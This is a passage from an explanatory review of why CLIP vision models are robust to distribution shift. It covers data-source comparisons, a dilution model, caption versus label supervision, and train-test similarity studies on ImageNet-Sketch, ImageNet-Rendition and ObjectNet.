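This version of CLIMP is 2.8 points ahead of RoPE-ViT on ImageNet but slightly behind it on renditions and sketches, so its effective robustness on those two tests is lower than RoPE-ViT's. On ImageNetV2, the two models have almost the same effective robustness, 4.5 and 4.2 points, when calculated with the curve from Andreassen and colleagues. Shabtay and colleagues compare raw accuracies and do not calculate effective robustness, and their robustness comparison leaves out ObjectNet.

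On renditions and sketches, architecture doesn't make up for a lack of training data either. OpenAI's ViT-B/16, a transformer of about the same size, scores 77.6% on ImageNet-Rendition and 48.3% on ImageNet-Sketch after training on 400 million images. All the image encoders in the CLIMP comparison started from weights trained on ImageNet, so the comparison is a less clean test of what a model learns from captioned web pictures. The results suggest that Mamba may be a better encoder for some purposes, but they don't overturn OpenAI's finding about robustness.

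### Comparing six sources of web images

Fang and colleagues compared only two image datasets, ImageNet and YFCC-15M. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues extended the comparison to six sources of captioned images in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022). They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each source separately and measured effective robustness on four tests.

| Dataset | Origin of the pictures | Pairs (millions) | Shifted tests on which it did best |
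|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC-15M | Flickr | 14.8 | none |
| LAION (a sample) | pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 15.5 | ImageNet-Rendition |
| Conceptual Captions | unspecified web pages | 9.6 | ImageNet-Rendition |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | a stock-image website | 15.5 | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-Rendition |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 | none |

All six sources produced the same line on ImageNetV2 but differed widely on the other tests, and no source was best on every test. On ImageNet-Rendition, three sources led with similar results. Careful editing didn't guarantee robustness, since Wikipedia's pictures did no better than those from less curated sources.

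The contents of each source may explain why it did best on particular tests. Random samples from Shutterstock include icons and vector illustrations, which are closer to sketches than most photographs are. RedCaps comes from 350 Reddit forums chosen because their users mostly post photographs and rarely post pictures of people. Many of these photographs are presumably casual pictures of things people own, like ObjectNet's. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it suggests that a source helps most on tests that resemble it. General variety would be more likely to help on all the tests.

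The next experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is even stronger evidence against a simple version of the variety view, in which a mixture of sources should produce more robust models than any one source. They trained CLIP on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The resulting models fell on a line between the lines for models trained on each source alone. Using all 30 million pairs did not change this, and varying the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. When they combined 2.7 million pairs from each of the six sources, the mixture produced less robust models on every test than the best single source for that test.

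A mixture may still be sensible for someone who cares about all the tests, because the best source for sketches is not the best for ObjectNet. But mixing sources did not combine their strengths. Nguyen and colleagues call this dilution, and they advise against making a dataset "diverse" by sampling at random from everything available.

Their models used at most 15 million pairs in most experiments, compared with OpenAI's 400 million. They expect the results to hold at larger scale for three reasons. OpenAI's own models follow a consistent trend from small to large, open CLIP models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer follow the same trend, and Miller and colleagues found that networks trained on 1% of a dataset fall on the same line as those trained on much more. This is good evidence that a source's line is stable across scales, but weaker evidence about mixtures, because a larger network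 trained on far more data might learn to use each source's strengths separately.

### Why mixing gives an intermediate result

Nguyen and colleagues explain dilution with a simplified model that has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. An image is a list of feature values,

$$x = y\,\theta + \text{noise},$$

where the vector $\theta$ describes how strongly each feature separates the classes in a given source. A linear classifier trained on that source learns approximately $\theta$. Each test $t$ has its own vector $\theta_t$, and the classifier's accuracy on it is

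$$\mathrm{acc}_t = \Phi\big(c\,\rho_t\cos(\theta_t,\theta)\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\rho_t$ is higher for tests with less noise, and the cosine is larger when the training source and the test rely on the same features. The constant $c$ covers everything else, including the number of training images and the details of the algorithm.

On the probit scale, which undoes $\Phi$, a model's accuracy on the shifted test divided by its accuracy on the standard test is

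$$\frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)} .$$

This ratio is the slope of the line. Since $c$ cancels out, more images or a better algorithm move a model along the line without changing the slope. That matches what Taori, Miller and their colleagues observed when they trained on subsets.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of mixing. Suppose the first feature is colour, which alone separates the classes in the photograph test, and the second is outline, which alone separates them in the sketch test, with equal noise in both tests. The slope is then the second entry of $\theta$ divided by the first.

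| Training source | $\theta$ | Slope | Accuracy on sketches when accuracy on photographs is 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | (4, 1) | 0.25 | 60% |
| Source B | (2, 2) | 1 | 84% |
| Equal mixture | (3, 1.5) | 0.5 | 69% |

Training on the mixture gives the average of the two vectors, weighted by the number of images from each source. The slope of this average always lies between the slopes of the two vectors, because adding the numerators and denominators of two fractions with positive denominators gives a fraction between them. For example, $(1+2)/(4+2)$ lies between $1/4$ and $2/2$. Adding any number of images from source A therefore makes the classifier less robust than training on source B alone.

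The most important simplification is the single linear classifier, which must use one set of weights for every picture, whereas a deep network could in principle learn separate features for photographs and drawings. The mathematics shows why dilution is possible, but the evidence that it happens in CLIP comes from the experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, in their simplified setting, filtering data with a more robust model produces a more robust classifier. LAION's creators ran the pictures and captions from Common Crawl through one of OpenAI's CLIP models and discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues have not shown that this filtering made models trained on LAION more robust. If it did, LAION's pictures are not an independent example of varied web images producing robustness, because OpenAI's CLIP helped to select them.

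### Measuring variety directly

Fang and colleagues show that training on YFCC's pictures makes models more robust than training on ImageNet's does. They attribute this to greater variety, but they don't measure variety. The two sets even share a major source, Flickr. *Quality Not Quantity* compares the "diversity" of its sources by caption length, image size and aspect ratio, which reveal little about what the pictures show.

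*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) makes a more direct comparison. It matched each caption in ImageNet-Captions to the LAION picture with the most similar caption, and kept the picture only if the two captions were close enough. The result approximates how ImageNet might look if its creators had chosen pictures by their text alone. In almost 70% of the classes, the LAION pictures differed more from one another than ImageNet's did, probably because ImageNet's annotators looked at the pictures before accepting them, which would favour typical examples. Many captions had no good match in LAION, so the comparison is imperfect, but it supports the premise that ImageNet is unusually uniform.

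However, greater variation within a class doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied it in the images (mostly labelled photographs) they used to pretrain networks. They then fine-tuned the networks to identify animals in pictures from wildlife cameras and tested them on pictures from other cameras.

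In one experiment, broad classes such as "dog" stayed fixed while the number of subclasses, such as breeds, varied. This had no effect on robustness. With 60,000 pictures in total, using more classes instead of more pictures per class also made no difference. Pretraining on objects alone gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on animals alone. The number of pictures mattered most. Pretraining on 25,000 helped noticeably, while 5,000 gave about the same robustness as no pretraining.

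Ramanujan and colleagues measured the effect of quantity in a different setting, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the claim that size doesn't matter. They varied the data used before fine-tuning, and a network with very little pretraining is close to one with none. Their experiments are good evidence against the idea that any kind of variety helps. But apart from some pretraining on computer-generated images, they used only photographs, so they don't show what happens when a training set includes drawings.

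Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of variety in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. They trained CLIP models mainly on photographs and added pictures from DomainNet, a collection that depicts the same classes in clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They kept the training sets similar in size and tested every model on the same sketches. The first four training sets contained no sketches of the test classes.

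| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Photographs, the other styles, and DomainNet sketches of other classes | 28.1 |
| Photographs, the other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Photographs, the other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

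Adding other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points even though the training data contained no sketches. This is the most direct support for the variety view, because Kempf and colleagues changed the mixture of styles and kept the rest of the training constant. Their main results used a ResNet-50 encoder with ImageNet-Captions as the base dataset, and results were consistent with other encoders and with larger base datasets of up to about 10 million images.

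Surprisingly, adding sketches slightly lowered accuracy in the third row. The added sketches showed classes that were also possible answers in the test, and Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut of assuming any sketch must belong to one of those classes. When they replaced these sketches with drawings from ImageNet-Sketch whose classes were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. A model can therefore learn something general about sketches from drawings of other things, as long as it doesn't also learn a misleading rule from them.

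Variety also had limits, as some styles helped much more than others and a few slightly reduced accuracy. The clearest failure was on doodles. After training on all the other styles and on doodles of some classes, the model recognised only 1.7% of doodles of the remaining classes, compared with 50.7% for the classes it had seen as doodles. Its internal processing of doodles overlapped less with its processing of other styles, which may be why knowledge of a class from those styles did not carry over to doodles.

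These results are compatible with dilution. A model trained only on photographs is poor at sketches, and adding other styles improves it. Performance on sketches falls when a less suitable source replaces part of one that already works well for them. On this reading, a model's robustness on sketches depends on how many of its training images help it learn features that also work on sketches, and variety helps to the extent that it adds such images. The last row of the table also shows that examples of the tested classes in the tested style help more than variety alone, which matters because CLIP's web images may well have included such examples.

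Kempf and colleagues did not test on ObjectNet, which contains only photographs, so their results explain less about CLIP's lead there. They also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures, using labels. These became more robust when the mixtures included more styles, as expected if variety explains the gap. But CLIP did better than the classifiers throughout, which is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that captions contribute little or nothing.

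## The view that captions teach more than labels

A label such as "Labrador" gives a network one fact about a picture, while a caption such as "pencil sketch of a Labrador on a sofa" also gives the medium, the setting and a second object. If a training batch also contains a photograph of a Labrador and a sketch of a cat, CLIP can match all three pictures to their captions only if its encoder registers both the animal and the medium. Because the two vary independently across captions, training encourages the encoder to represent them separately. If it does, a sketch of a Labrador can still match "a photo of a Labrador" better than it matches the prompts for other classes, because the change of medium leaves the dog features intact.

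This view would explain why the CLIP models of Kempf and colleagues did better than classifiers trained on the same pictures. It fits less well with the results on ImageNet-Captions, where caption-trained models were no more robust than classifiers. The difference may be partly because captions vary a lot in the information they give about a picture.

### Captions compared with images alone

*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of a picture to each other rather than pictures to captions. Both methods were trained on the same pictures, with a ResNet-50 image encoder and the same cropping and recolouring. CLIP's features were clearly less useful when it was trained with its usual simple crops instead.

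They froze each encoder, fitted linear probes on 12 other datasets (cars, flowers, food, textures and so on) and averaged the accuracies. The average measures how useful the features are for new tasks, which isn't the same as robustness. Their main results don't include ObjectNet, ImageNet-Rendition or ImageNet-Sketch.

The next table gives these averages, in percent, after training on 100,000 to 120,000 pictures. COCO contains everyday photographs, each with five captions written by paid workers told to describe the important parts of the scene. Conceptual Captions has filtered text from web pages, and YFCC has the titles Flickr users gave their photographs. BLIP is a captioning model. A dash means there is no result.

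| Pictures | No captions (SimCLR) | One original caption | One BLIP caption | Five captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 56.0 | 57.5 | – | 61.3 (human) |
| Conceptual Captions | 55.9 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 57.8 (BLIP) |
| YFCC | 55.5 | 34.7 | 54.8 | 58.8 (BLIP) |

SimCLR does about equally well on all three sets, so the pictures are of similar value. CLIP's results depend heavily on the text. Replacing YFCC's titles with BLIP captions raised accuracy by 20 points with the pictures unchanged. People who post a photograph rarely state what anyone can see in it, so the titles are a poor guide to the contents. (BLIP learned from many other captioned pictures, so its captions also bring in outside knowledge.)

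Poorer captions need more data before they help. CLIP overtook SimCLR at roughly 50,000 pictures on COCO, 200,000 on Conceptual Captions and 500,000 on YFCC. Beyond those sizes, giving SimCLR more pictures did not close the gap. ImageNet-Captions, whose text also comes from Flickr, is just below the size at which YFCC's captions began to help, so Fang and colleagues' test on it may have been too small to show a benefit from captions. But their experiment on YFCC-15M was far above that size, and a classifier still nearly matched CLIP.

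Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether a sentence teaches a model more than a list of objects, using artificial captions made from COCO's object labels. Captions that named every labelled object, with one fixed word for each kind of object, gave 59.2%, compared with 57.5% for a single human caption. With five captions per picture, human captions gave 61.3% and the best artificial ones 59.3%. Human captions evidently contain something useful beyond object names, but a model needs several per picture to benefit, and most web pictures come with one.

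SimCLR is no longer the strongest image-only method; Meta's DINOv3 (2025), for example, learned from a web-scale image collection without captions. Such a model has no text encoder, so it needs a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels before it can label a drawing. Because it is not zero-shot, the fair comparison is with a linear probe on CLIP.

### A theory of how captions could help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, derive two mechanisms by which captions could make a model robust. In their first example, cows nearly always stand on grass. Grass looks much the same in every picture, while cows vary in shape and colour, so the grass is easier for an ordinary classifier to learn. A contrastive model also has to tell apart the captions of different cow pictures. Grass doesn't help it do that, so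 it has to learn about the cows. Xue and colleagues call this intra-class contrasting.

In the simplest version, the two classes are cows ($y = +1$) and, say, camels ($y = -1$). Each picture has an animal feature $z_1$, which equals $y$ plus random variation with a variance of 1, and a background feature $z_2$, which is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. The background almost always matches the animal in training and is random in the test. Xue and colleagues show that, after contrastive training, the similarity between a picture with features $z$ and a caption with features $z'$ is roughly

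$$s(z, z') = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, z_i z'_j ,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the average product of feature $i$ in the training pictures and feature $j$ in their captions. The calculation for a cow on sand goes like this:

1. The animal feature multiplied by itself averages $1 + 1 = 2$, where the second 1 is the variance. The background multiplied by the animal feature averages about 1.
2. The prompt for "cow" mentions only the animal, so its features are $(1, 0)$. The picture's similarity to it is $2z_1 + z_2$.
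3. A typical cow on sand has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$. The similarity is $+1$, and the model correctly answers "cow".
4. An ordinary classifier gives the background at least 1.5 times the weight of the animal. Its score is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so it answers "camel".

Variation among cows raises the weight on the animal feature only if the captions describe that variation. If every caption is just "cow" or "camel", the 2 in step 2 becomes a 1, and putting 1 into the formula gives the last row of the table.

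| Model | Usual background | Wrong background | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 99% | at most 33% | at most 67% |
| Contrastive, detailed captions | 93% | 69% | 81% |
| Contrastive, class names only | 98% | 50% | 74% |

No model could score above about 85% on the whole test. Describing the grass in more detail makes almost no difference, because it doesn't change how strongly grass is correlated with cows.

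The second mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, uses objects other than the main subject. Suppose every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but some pictures of wolves have bare trees in the background. The label "wolf" doesn't identify those trees, but a caption that mentions them lets the model learn that trees needn't be green.

This second mechanism needs many classes. In Xue and colleagues' example, the misleading feature (green) is ten times as strong as the true one, and background features are a third as strong as those of the main subject. An ordinary classifier is at most 60% accurate in this case. By their formula, if the captions mention every feature, the contrastive model classifies every image correctly with more than about 3,600 classes, but is at most 50% accurate with fewer. With 10,000 classes, perfect accuracy requires captions that mention at least 36% of the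 background features. If the misleading feature is only twice as strong as the true one, about 130 classes are enough. Web captions cover far more than 3,600 kinds of thing, so CLIP could plausibly benefit, whereas a model trained on only ImageNet's 1,000 classes might not.

The proofs assume linear encoders, a simplified contrastive loss and invented features, so they show that captions can help, but not that they did so in CLIP. The theory also concerns familiar clues in new combinations. This fits a teapot on a bathroom floor in ObjectNet fairly well, but a pencil sketch differs from a photograph in more than how the clues are combined.

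The experiments on real pictures support this view less strongly than the theory does. In the main comparison, Xue and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on top of CLIP's frozen encoders, using COCO and Conceptual Captions. The encoders had already been trained on 400 million captioned pictures, so even the networks trained with labels started from features learned from captions. The contrastive networks were more robust relative to their accuracy on familiar pictures, but that accuracy was lower than the label-trained networks', and both kinds had similar accuracy on the shifted tests. Replacing the captions with bare labels reduced robustness, as the theory predicts.

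Xue and colleagues trained full models from scratch in only one test, in which they changed the loss so that it no longer contrasted pictures with captions from the same class. The models became less robust, but the same change had no visible effect in the small networks.

### Classifiers trained on labels taken from captions

If captions teach more than labels, a network that gets only a class name from each caption should do worse than a CLIP model trained on the same pictures. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) tested this in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*. They searched captions for class names, much as Fang and colleagues had done, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the resulting labels with cross-entropy loss. They also trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the same pictures and their full captions.

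Their main measure of robustness is average accuracy on four shifted tests: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Rendition, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. The tests don't include ObjectNet. Unlike effective robustness, this average doesn't adjust for a model's accuracy on ImageNet. Conceptual 12M is another set of captioned web pictures.

| Pictures (millions) | Learned from | ImageNet | ImageNet-Rendition | ImageNet-Sketch | Average of four |
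|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC (3.9) | captions | 23.8 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| YFCC (3.9) | labels | 20.8 | 8.5 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| Conceptual 12M (2.4) | captions | 18.9 | 29.3 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Conceptual 12M (2.4) | labels | 21.1 | 32.4 | 12.7 | 17.0 |
| LAION (2.6) | captions | 33.2 | 39.8 | 21.7 | 24.2 |
| LAION (2.6) | labels | 31.3 | 29.9 | 25.9 | 21.6 |

CLIP does better than the classifier when both are trained on YFCC, and slightly worse when both are trained on Conceptual 12M. When both are trained on LAION, the classifier is 4.2 points ahead on sketches and CLIP is 9.9 points ahead on renditions. These two tests share thousands of drawings, so CLIP's advantage on renditions probably comes from the other pictures in the renditions test, such as sculptures, toys and tattoos. Feuer and colleagues don't report which kinds of rendition account for the advantage.

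The claim that classifiers can be more robust than CLIP rests partly on results from larger training sets. A classifier trained on 8 million LAION pictures averaged 28.6% on the shifted tests, compared with 25.7% for a CLIP model trained on 13.7 million. But only about a fifth of LAION's captions contain a match, so the 8 million labelled pictures must have been drawn from a larger sample than CLIP's 13.7 million. Unlike the comparison in the table, this one doesn't hold the pictures constant.

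Both LAION models in the table are far more robust than networks trained on ImageNet's pictures. Interpolation between Fang and colleagues' classifiers suggests that such a network with 31.3% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 12% on renditions and 4% on sketches. The LAION classifier scores 29.9% and 25.9%. Its advantage is about two thirds of CLIP's on renditions and larger than CLIP's on sketches, although it learned from the captions only which of 1,000 names to attach to each picture.

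### The JANuS experiments

The models in that table are too inaccurate for practical use, and trends among weak models may not hold for strong ones. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, therefore limited the task to 100 ImageNet classes, on which a network can become accurate with much less data. They assembled JANuS, a collection of labelled and captioned pictures from four sources: ImageNet, OpenImages (labelled Flickr photographs), LAION and YFCC. The labels for the last two come from names found in captions.

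Robustness is the plain average over the same four tests, which do not include ObjectNet. ImageNet-Rendition and ImageNet-A share only 35 classes with the chosen 100, so half of the average depends on those 35. All rows except the last are for a ResNet-50 trained on labels. The CLIP figures come from the 2022 paper by Feuer and colleagues, which used the same 100 classes.

| Training pictures | Approximate number | ImageNet, 100 classes | Average of four shifted tests |
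|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| The same, with OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| The same 100 ImageNet classes, with LAION | 480,000 | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS with more of YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 90.0 | 70.7 |

The largest classifier matches CLIP on both measures after training on less than 1% as many pictures. The two rows with 1.2 million pictures are better evidence about the cause. The network trained on JANuS is 4.8 points less accurate on ImageNet photographs than the one trained on all of ImageNet, but 15.0 points more accurate on the shifted tests. Neither higher general accuracy nor the number of pictures can explain this gain.

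Feuer and colleagues also trained models with CLIP's loss on JANuS and found no robustness advantage at any dataset size. From about 480,000 pictures upwards, the label-trained networks were more robust. This comparison may not settle the question, because JANuS stops at 2.4 million pictures and Santurkar and colleagues' results suggest that contrastive training on captions needs a lot of data before it helps. In a wider survey of more than 650 existing models, Feuer and colleagues found limited signs of an advantage for caption-trained models above 400 million pictures, but no public classifier had been trained on enough labelled pictures to check this.

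The result is also limited to a classifier with 100 classes, chosen in advance, and a training set collected for them. It doesn't show that 2.4 million pictures can replace 400 million in general, because CLIP wasn't trained for a fixed list of classes and can be given a new one at any time. JANuS isn't independent of CLIP either, since CLIP was used to help select LAION's pictures.

### What differs inside robust models

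If captions teach more than labels, CLIP's encoder should represent more things separately. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) looked for this in the last layer of 39 models. These included zero-shot CLIP models trained on several web datasets, the same models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and the non-robust CLIP models that Fang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet-Captions. The study is useful here because that last group learned from captions without becoming robust.

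Crabbé and colleagues counted the concepts a model encodes, using 63,305 pictures marked with 1,197 concepts, including objects, scenes, colours and textures. They counted a concept as encoded if some direction in the model's feature space reliably separated the pictures that contained it from those that didn't. Zero-shot CLIP models encoded many more concepts than ordinary classifiers, and fine-tuning removed some. For CoCa, a related model that also learns from captions, fine-tuning reduced the count from 674 to 530 in a small version and from 747 to 629 in a large one.

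Two of the three ImageNet-Captions models, one trained on the photographers' titles and the other on titles and descriptions, also encoded many concepts, about as many as some robust models. The third, whose captions also included the photographers' tags, encoded barely more than an ordinary ResNet-50. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that the number of concepts is related to the language used in training and doesn't indicate robustness. This supports the claim that captions give the encoder richer features, but counts against the further claim that richer features are enough to make it robust.

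Robust models did have something else in common. In many of them, a few features took values far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues measured these outlier features with the kurtosis of the feature vector,

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 ,$$

where $h_1, \dots, h_d$ are the features for one picture and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their mean and standard deviation. Values that follow a bell curve give about 3. If 99 features are equal and one is much larger, the result is about 98. None of the non-robust models was clearly above 3, including those trained on ImageNet-Captions.

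High kurtosis seems to be a sign of robustness, but low kurtosis doesn't rule it out. Fine-tuning the small CoCa model reduced its kurtosis from 12.0 to 3.6, and it still had 14 points of effective robustness. Outlier features also may not cause robustness. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that both result from training on large and varied data. If so, the property that best separates robust from non-robust models also suggests that the training images matter more than the captions.

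### Direct and indirect effects of text

Captions could make a model robust directly, through what the encoder learns from the words, or indirectly, by making varied pictures easy to find and label. Feuer and colleagues ran several smaller experiments that help separate these effects.

One experiment shows that captions have a direct effect on accuracy. Researchers removed every picture from YFCC whose caption contained the name of an ImageNet class, then trained CLIP on the remaining 10 million. A classifier that relied on finding those names would have had no training pictures. CLIP still reached 12.7% on ImageNet, far above chance. In the 2023 paper, Feuer and colleagues report that the same model got 32.9% on the 100 mixed classes but only 3.4% on 100 breeds of dog, so the captions had taught it little beyond broad distinctions.

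Another experiment tested whether the extra words in captions also improve robustness. Feuer and colleagues trained CLIP on their 100-class ImageNet set twice, once with the full Flickr captions and once after deleting every word that didn't occur in a class name or the prompt. Deleting the words lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 47.6% on ImageNet photographs and from 21.7% to 17.7% on the shifted tests. In both cases, accuracy on the shifted tests was about 37 to 38% of accuracy on ImageNet photographs. The extra words therefore improved both accuracies by nearly the same proportion, which is what one would expect if they taught the model more about the objects without making it less dependent on photographs. However, these captions came with ImageNet's own pictures, few of which are drawings.

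They also had a large CLIP model label the 100-class set and trained a ResNet-50 on those labels, about 90% of which matched the human labels. The network averaged 31.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 33.3% for one trained on the human labels. Labels from a robust, caption-trained model did not make the new network robust when the pictures came from ImageNet.

The evidence is therefore stronger for the indirect effect than for the direct one. The indirect effect also fits Feuer and colleagues' view that captions mainly serve to filter and label a dataset.

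Captions are still likely to have a direct effect on robustness for renditions, where CLIP beat the classifier by 9.9 points on the same LAION pictures. Kempf and colleagues' results also suggest this. The effect may grow with scale, or with captions that describe a picture more fully than Flickr titles do. There is much less evidence for ObjectNet. Both papers by Feuer and colleagues leave it out, and the clearest matched comparison is still the one on ImageNet-Captions, where Fang and colleagues found a lead of about two points.

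## The view that CLIP had already seen images like the tests

The web has many drawings, paintings, cartoons and pictures of toys, while ImageNet has very few. A standard ImageNet model has therefore had little training on pencil sketches, but CLIP has probably had more. On this view, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition test ResNet-101 on new kinds of images but test CLIP on kinds it was trained on. CLIP's 35-point lead over ResNet-101 on sketches would then come from training on more sketches rather than from a better ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

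Supporters of the variety view also attribute CLIP's advantage to its training images, but they expect varied images to help even with kinds of picture that the training set lacks. If CLIP does better because it had already seen images like the tests, it should lose most of its advantage on any kind of picture missing from its training set.

CLIP could have been exposed to the tests in three ways:

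- exact copies, where a test picture itself is in the training set, perhaps cropped or resized
- close look-alikes, such as another pencil sketch of the same breed of dog in a similar pose
- the same visual style, such as pencil sketches of anything at all.

### Exact copies

If a test picture is in the training set, a model may simply memorise its caption. OpenAI didn't remove such pictures before training CLIP, because that would have required knowing every test that anyone might later use. It measured the overlap afterwards:

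1. For each test set, OpenAI ran a program that looks for near-duplicates in the training data, checked the matches by hand, and chose a similarity threshold that kept false matches rare.
2. It divided the test pictures into those with a match and those without.
3. It subtracted CLIP's accuracy on the pictures without a match from its accuracy on the whole set. The difference estimates how much the copies inflated the score.

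If 30 of 1,000 test pictures had copies in CLIP's training data, and CLIP classified 90% of those and 60% of the rest correctly, the copies would raise its overall score by 0.9 points, from 60% to 60.9%.

OpenAI checked 35 datasets for images that were also in CLIP's training set and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The copies changed CLIP's score by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets. The largest increase was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. The largest overlap was 21.5%, in a test of recognising which country a photograph comes from, but the copies raised that score by only 0.2 points. Their captions often didn't mention the location, so memorising them would have been little help. OpenAI found no copies of ObjectNet's pictures, which were newer than CLIP's training set.

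This analysis has two weaknesses. OpenAI could not check how many copies its program missed among 400 million pictures. The pictures with copies may also be easier or harder than the others, which would distort the comparison. In one set of video frames, many of the frames flagged as copies were completely black, and CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the flagged frames than on the rest.

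Outside researchers can't search CLIP's private training set, so they use LAION, which is a reasonable substitute. A small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, scores 62.9% on ImageNet and 43.9% on ObjectNet when trained on LAION-400M, and 63.4% and 44.1% when trained on OpenAI's data. The LAION version scores 7 points higher on sketches. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) counts the test images that have a near-copy in LAION-400M or in ImageNet's training set.

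| Test set | Pictures | With a near-copy in ImageNet's training set | With a near-copy in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

About 3.1% of the sketches have a near-copy in LAION-400M. CLIP classified up to 69% of these sketches correctly, compared with about 49% of all sketches, so the copies probably add around 0.6 points to its score. Even if CLIP classified every copied sketch correctly and would have missed all of them without the copies, the copies would add only 3.1 points, which can't explain a 35-point lead.

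Standard ImageNet models have a similar small advantage on photographs, because ImageNet's training set has near-copies of 2.7% of the validation pictures.

### Early evidence from Instagram

The idea that exposure to a style matters is older than CLIP. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested that pretraining on Instagram pictures helped so much on ImageNet-Rendition because Instagram contains renditions.

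The scores from 2021 fit this explanation. The Instagram-trained FixResNeXt-101 is less accurate than Noisy Student by 1.9 points on ImageNet and 10.7 points on ObjectNet's photographs, but more accurate by 5.3 points on renditions and 11.5 points on sketches. A training set rich in artwork could produce this pattern, although the two networks also differ in architecture and training method.

### Removing the look-alikes

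In their 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues also examined pictures that are similar to a test picture without being copies. They used a CLIP image encoder to turn each picture into a vector and measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A value of 1 means the encoder treats the two pictures as identical.

Similarity to the training set predicted accuracy well. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when their closest match in LAION had a similarity of 0.38, compared with up to 69% when the closest match was a near-copy. This correlation doesn't prove that the similar pictures caused the higher accuracy, because a plain drawing of a popular subject is likely to have many similar pictures on the web and also likely to be easy to recognise.

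To test for a causal effect, the researchers removed look-alikes from LAION and trained CLIP again. They took the threshold for removal from ImageNet. For each test picture $t$, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and recorded its similarity:

$$g(t) = \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z).$$

They then removed every LAION picture $x$ for which $s(t, x) > g(t)$ for at least one test picture $t$. In a made-up example, suppose the ImageNet photograph most similar to a sketch of a banana has a similarity of 0.6 to it. They would remove LAION pictures with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to that sketch, but keep one with 0.55 unless it was too similar to another test picture. Afterwards, no test picture has a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet.

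Training CLIP many times on 400 million pictures would have been too expensive, so the researchers first removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million. They also added ImageNet's training photographs, with captions such as "a photo of a banana", so that both training sets contained the closest ImageNet match. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch on each version.

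| Look-alikes removed | Pictures removed (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-Rendition | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Of ImageNet-Rendition | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Of ObjectNet | 0.3 | 68.8 | 50.1 | 72.8 | 43.7 |
| Of all six tests | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

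(The six tests are the four in the table, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A.)

Removing the look-alikes of ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, and removing those of all six tests lowered it by 6.1. ObjectNet had few look-alikes to remove, and accuracy on it barely changed. ObjectNet scores varied by more than a point between versions that should not have affected them, so the small changes in the last column are probably due to chance.

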